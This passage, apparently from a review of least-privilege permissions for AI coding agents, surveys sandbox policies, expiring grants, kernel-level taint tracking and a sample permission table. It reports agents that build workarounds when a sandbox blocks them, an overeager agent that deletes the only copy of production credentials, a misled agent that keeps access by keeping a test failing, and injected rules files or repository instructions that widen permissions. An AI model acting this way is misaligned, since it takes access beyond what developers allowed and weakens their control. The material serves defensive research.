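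Removing a permission proves nothing if another covers the same access. For example, if the rules file also requests the whole folder, the agent can still read the archive after losing the specific permission for it. Aletheia therefore checks that each removal reduces what the sandbox allows. The tests also have to come from outside the rules file, or an attacker could define a finished job as one that includes the upload.

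Aletheia flagged all 314 attack files from a collection called AIShellJack. It also flagged three of 85 harmless files, most of which came from real repositories. Checking a harmless file took about 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

All these tests used the same renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function needs so little access that almost any extra request is unnecessary, which probably made the attacks easy to catch. The low number of false alarms may also depend on how broad the baseline was, because Aletheia can't flag a permission the baseline already covers.

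A flagged permission isn't necessarily malicious. Access to a package registry is useless for renaming a function but essential for publishing a release. *SkillScope* (2026), which studies the skills that developers add to agents, finds that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, since the agent may have chosen a bad plan.

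A developer also can't safely remove everything Aletheia reports. An agent with two editing tools can lose either one and still do the job, but it can't lose both. A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. About 30 to 33 percent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, and 3.2 percent of Google tasks, had more than one minimal set, and the alternatives always authorized different operations. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

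### Whether agents can judge what they need

Fitting permissions to the task would be much easier if the agent could work out the right ones before starting. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 terminal tasks. Given a task and its environment, the model had to specify which files the agent could read, write or execute. People had reviewed the reference answers.

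Leading models often produced policies that left out access a later step needed while granting access to unused or sensitive files. In the failing-test job, such a policy might block the test runner's temporary folder but expose the .env file. More reasoning didn't help. It made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, granting either too much access or too little.

Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first simulated the task to list everything it might need, then checked whether the task justified each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8 percent for models that tended to grant too little, and it made attacks less successful against every model tested.

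Agents also use more access than they need when a narrower option is available. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studied how agents choose between tools with different privileges. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites its main result, that 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30 percent of cases. General safety training didn't reliably prevent this, but further training aimed at the problem reduced it.

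Vague requests make good judgment harder. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to clean up a folder. A cautious agent removes the obvious rubbish and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes .env.old, which holds the only copy of the production credentials.

A model can therefore draft a permission set, but it shouldn't make the final decision. It should write the draft before it reads the repository, because an instruction planted there could lead it to include more permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern about systems that derive permissions from the wording of a request.

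### What narrow limits cost

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse agents do under the kinds of restrictions that companies use. They ran 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, three times under each of three policies. The open policy gave the agent administrator rights, and the middle one removed them. The strict policy also limited network access to a fixed list of approved domains and allowed writing only to a workspace and a few other folders. It didn't restrict reading, so the results don't show how hiding files would affect performance.

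Seven tasks were impossible under the strict policy. The table shows the results for the other 82.

| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the loss came from removing administrator rights. An agent on a developer's laptop usually runs without them, so the further drop of 1.8 points may better indicate how much file and network limits would reduce performance there.

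Agents differed widely around these averages. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 points under the strict policy, but its cost rose by 167 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18.3 points, while its cost rose by 21 percent.

Blocked agents rarely gave up. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strict policy. The typical cost was roughly triple that under the open policy, almost always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling its tools from source. The agents didn't know about the policy and saw only ordinary error messages when it blocked them. Some of this waste is probably avoidable, given how much Cursor's agents improved once error messages named the restriction.

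The losses were also predictable. Before testing any agents, the researchers ran each task's reference solution under the strict policy. Agents' success fell only from 73.8 to 71.8 percent on tasks where that solution still worked, but from 70.3 to 54.5 percent on tasks where it failed and another solution existed.

The strict policy was the same for every task. The reference solutions used 30 domains, 21 of which weren't on the allowed list, and the researchers deliberately kept those 21 blocked. The study therefore measures how much a general company policy hinders the agent, and limits chosen for each task might hinder it less.

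### Grants that end

An agent may need a permission for one step but not the next. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program between the model and its tools that withdraws temporary access when the reason for it ends.

PORTICO works from a task contract, a file that lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later and what it may never have. In the main example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file to another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests the second file, PORTICO checks the contract and issues a handle that lets the agent read and write that file during this part of the work. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle, and any attempt to reuse it fails. The handle resembles the capabilities Hardy preferred, except that it expires.

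The model can't extend a grant by claiming that it still needs the file. PORTICO relies on events that it or the surrounding software can observe, such as the result of a test it launched or a person's approval. But the example contract also lets the agent edit the test, so a misled agent could keep its access by making the test continue to fail, at least until that phase of the work ended.

Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO on 37 small tasks, many of which needed more access than the starting set allowed. The model completed 21 percent of runs with only the starting set and 87 percent when it could request more access, compared with 97 percent under a conventional sandbox. PORTICO recorded no forbidden actions, but the same contract defined what PORTICO blocked and what counted as forbidden, so this result mainly confirms that the enforcement worked.

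Another comparison tested PORTICO against a version that issued the same grants but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. Afterwards, PORTICO blocked the old access in all ten, while the other version still allowed it.

In some tests on real repositories, withdrawing access kept agents from finishing some runs. They finished 31 of 42 with PORTICO and all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Some grants ended too early, and the agent had no approved way to renew them or didn't ask. Santos-Grueiro prefers this kind of failure because developers can see an unfinished task but often don't notice unnecessary access.

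Ending a grant is more useful for writing and network access than for reading, because a file's contents stay in the model's context after the handle expires. PORTICO controls only the actions that pass through it, so a test suite still needs a sandbox. The study didn't measure how long contracts take to write.

Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* is stricter about changing permissions during a task. The agent gets a credential that expires when the task ends, and a record of its activity can show whether the permissions were too broad or too narrow. A person reviews any proposed change, which then applies only to future tasks. This prevents an injected instruction from widening the current task's permissions, but it also prevents the agent from getting additional access that it discovers it needs halfway through.

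### Rules that follow processes

The operating system has to apply rules to processes to limit the programs that a command starts. Type enforcement, which Boebert and Kain proposed in 1985, does this with a table. As *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* explains, the system puts each running program in a domain and each file in a type, and the table lists what each domain may do to each type. The system refuses anything the table omits. An auditor can check the whole policy by reading the table, but could hardly do the same with a denylist of hundreds of commands.

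*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also tracks what a process has done. The system runs in the Linux kernel and labels processes, files and network connections. A process that reads .env gets a label, any program it starts inherits the label, and a rule can stop labelled processes from connecting to outside servers. Rules can also list permitted destinations, so a developer could let the failing test read the database password and then connect only to the database. An ordinary path rule can't express that restriction.

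Someone still has to write the rules. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 projects and found that only about a quarter of the enforceable policies included all the details needed to write a rule. The rest required knowledge of the project or task, such as which command runs "the full test suite". ActPlane lets the agent fill in these details and add its own rules, but not weaken rules set before it started, so a confused agent may restrict itself badly but can't give itself more access.

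In a test on 190 recorded pieces of agent work, ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8 percent of cases, compared with 45.3 to 48.9 percent for three systems that check tool calls. Its advantage was greatest when a script or build step hid the forbidden action. But it also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 cases that followed the rules, and it slowed work by 1.9 to 8.4 percent.

Labels accumulate during a session and can eventually block legitimate work. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess, which clears inherited labels. The agent must not be able to do this itself, because it could then remove a label that a safety rule depends on.

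Inheritance also conflicts with Roy's rule that the compiler may read certain files but the agent may not. When the agent starts the compiler, the compiler inherits the agent's label, so ActPlane would block both and the build would fail. An exception for the compiler would fix the build, but the agent could then use the compiler to print the files. SELinux, which adds type enforcement to Linux, avoids the inheritance problem, but the agent could still read the files through the compiler.

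### "Always allow"

A standing grant is a permission that lasts beyond the current task, such as the rule a harness saves when a user chooses "always allow". Because it outlasts the task, unlike PORTICO's temporary handle, it should cover only actions whose effects stay much the same from one task to the next.

Course slides from UT Austin include sensible sample permission settings for Claude Code. The settings always allow commands that show git's status, changes and history, list folders or search text. They forbid administrator commands, forced pushes that can overwrite shared history, and reading SSH keys. For Codex, the slides advise adding writable folders one at a time.

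It is risky to save a rule that always allows the test command, because the command's effects depend on code that the agent may have just changed. Such a rule can also let the command run outside the sandbox. It is safer to save no rule for it and let the harness run it automatically inside the sandbox.

Where the harness stores a grant affects which projects it covers and who can change it. Codex keeps its main settings in the user's home folder. Claude Code saves command approvals with the project, so a grant for one repository doesn't apply to another, but it is stored close to the files the agent edits. If the agent can write to the settings file, one edit could allow any later command.

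Joshi therefore requires that the model be unable to create or change standing grants, and Crewroom passed its tests for this. Protected paths can help enforce this requirement if they also stop the agent from creating a settings file where none exists.

### A permission set for the failing test

Tight limits are worth the trouble where a mistake could affect other people or be hard to undo, as with credentials, the network, the company database and files that run later. Making every permission that narrow would be a mistake. If the developer listed individual source files, the agent would have to stop whenever the bug was in a different file. Letting it read the whole project adds little risk in a sandbox with no open network and no valuable secrets.

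| Resource | Access | When it ends or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and tests | Read and write, in a copy of the project | The developer reviews the changes when the task ends |
| Build file and release pipeline | Read | The developer approves a specific edit if the fix needs one |
| Editor, git and agent settings | No changes | Only the developer edits these, outside the session |
| Compiler and installed packages | Read and run | When the task ends |
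| The real .env file | None; the copy contains an invented password | No exception |
| Home folder, cloud key and the harness's login | None | No exception |
| Package registry | Downloads through a proxy | When the installation finishes |
| Temporary database in the sandbox | Full | The sandbox deletes it when the task ends |
| Company database | None at first | The developer approves a single test run with a read-only account |
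| Publishing changes | None | The developer publishes after the review |

Before starting the agent, the developer should take the tests that already pass and run them inside these limits. If one fails, the permissions are probably missing something, and finding out then costs less than paying an agent to build a workaround. The developer can also use Aletheia's method by removing the registry connection and running the tests again. If they still pass, the job may not need the connection.

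If the agent uses helper agents, they don't all need the same access. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that a single policy for the whole task can't give two agents different authority. A helper that only searches for the cause of a failing test could work without write access or access to the database.

These permissions should produce few prompts for most failing tests. The agent can read, edit and test freely in the sandbox, and it needs the developer's approval only to install a package, change the build or use real data. Approval to use the company database should cover one run rather than last until the test passes, because the agent can edit the test.
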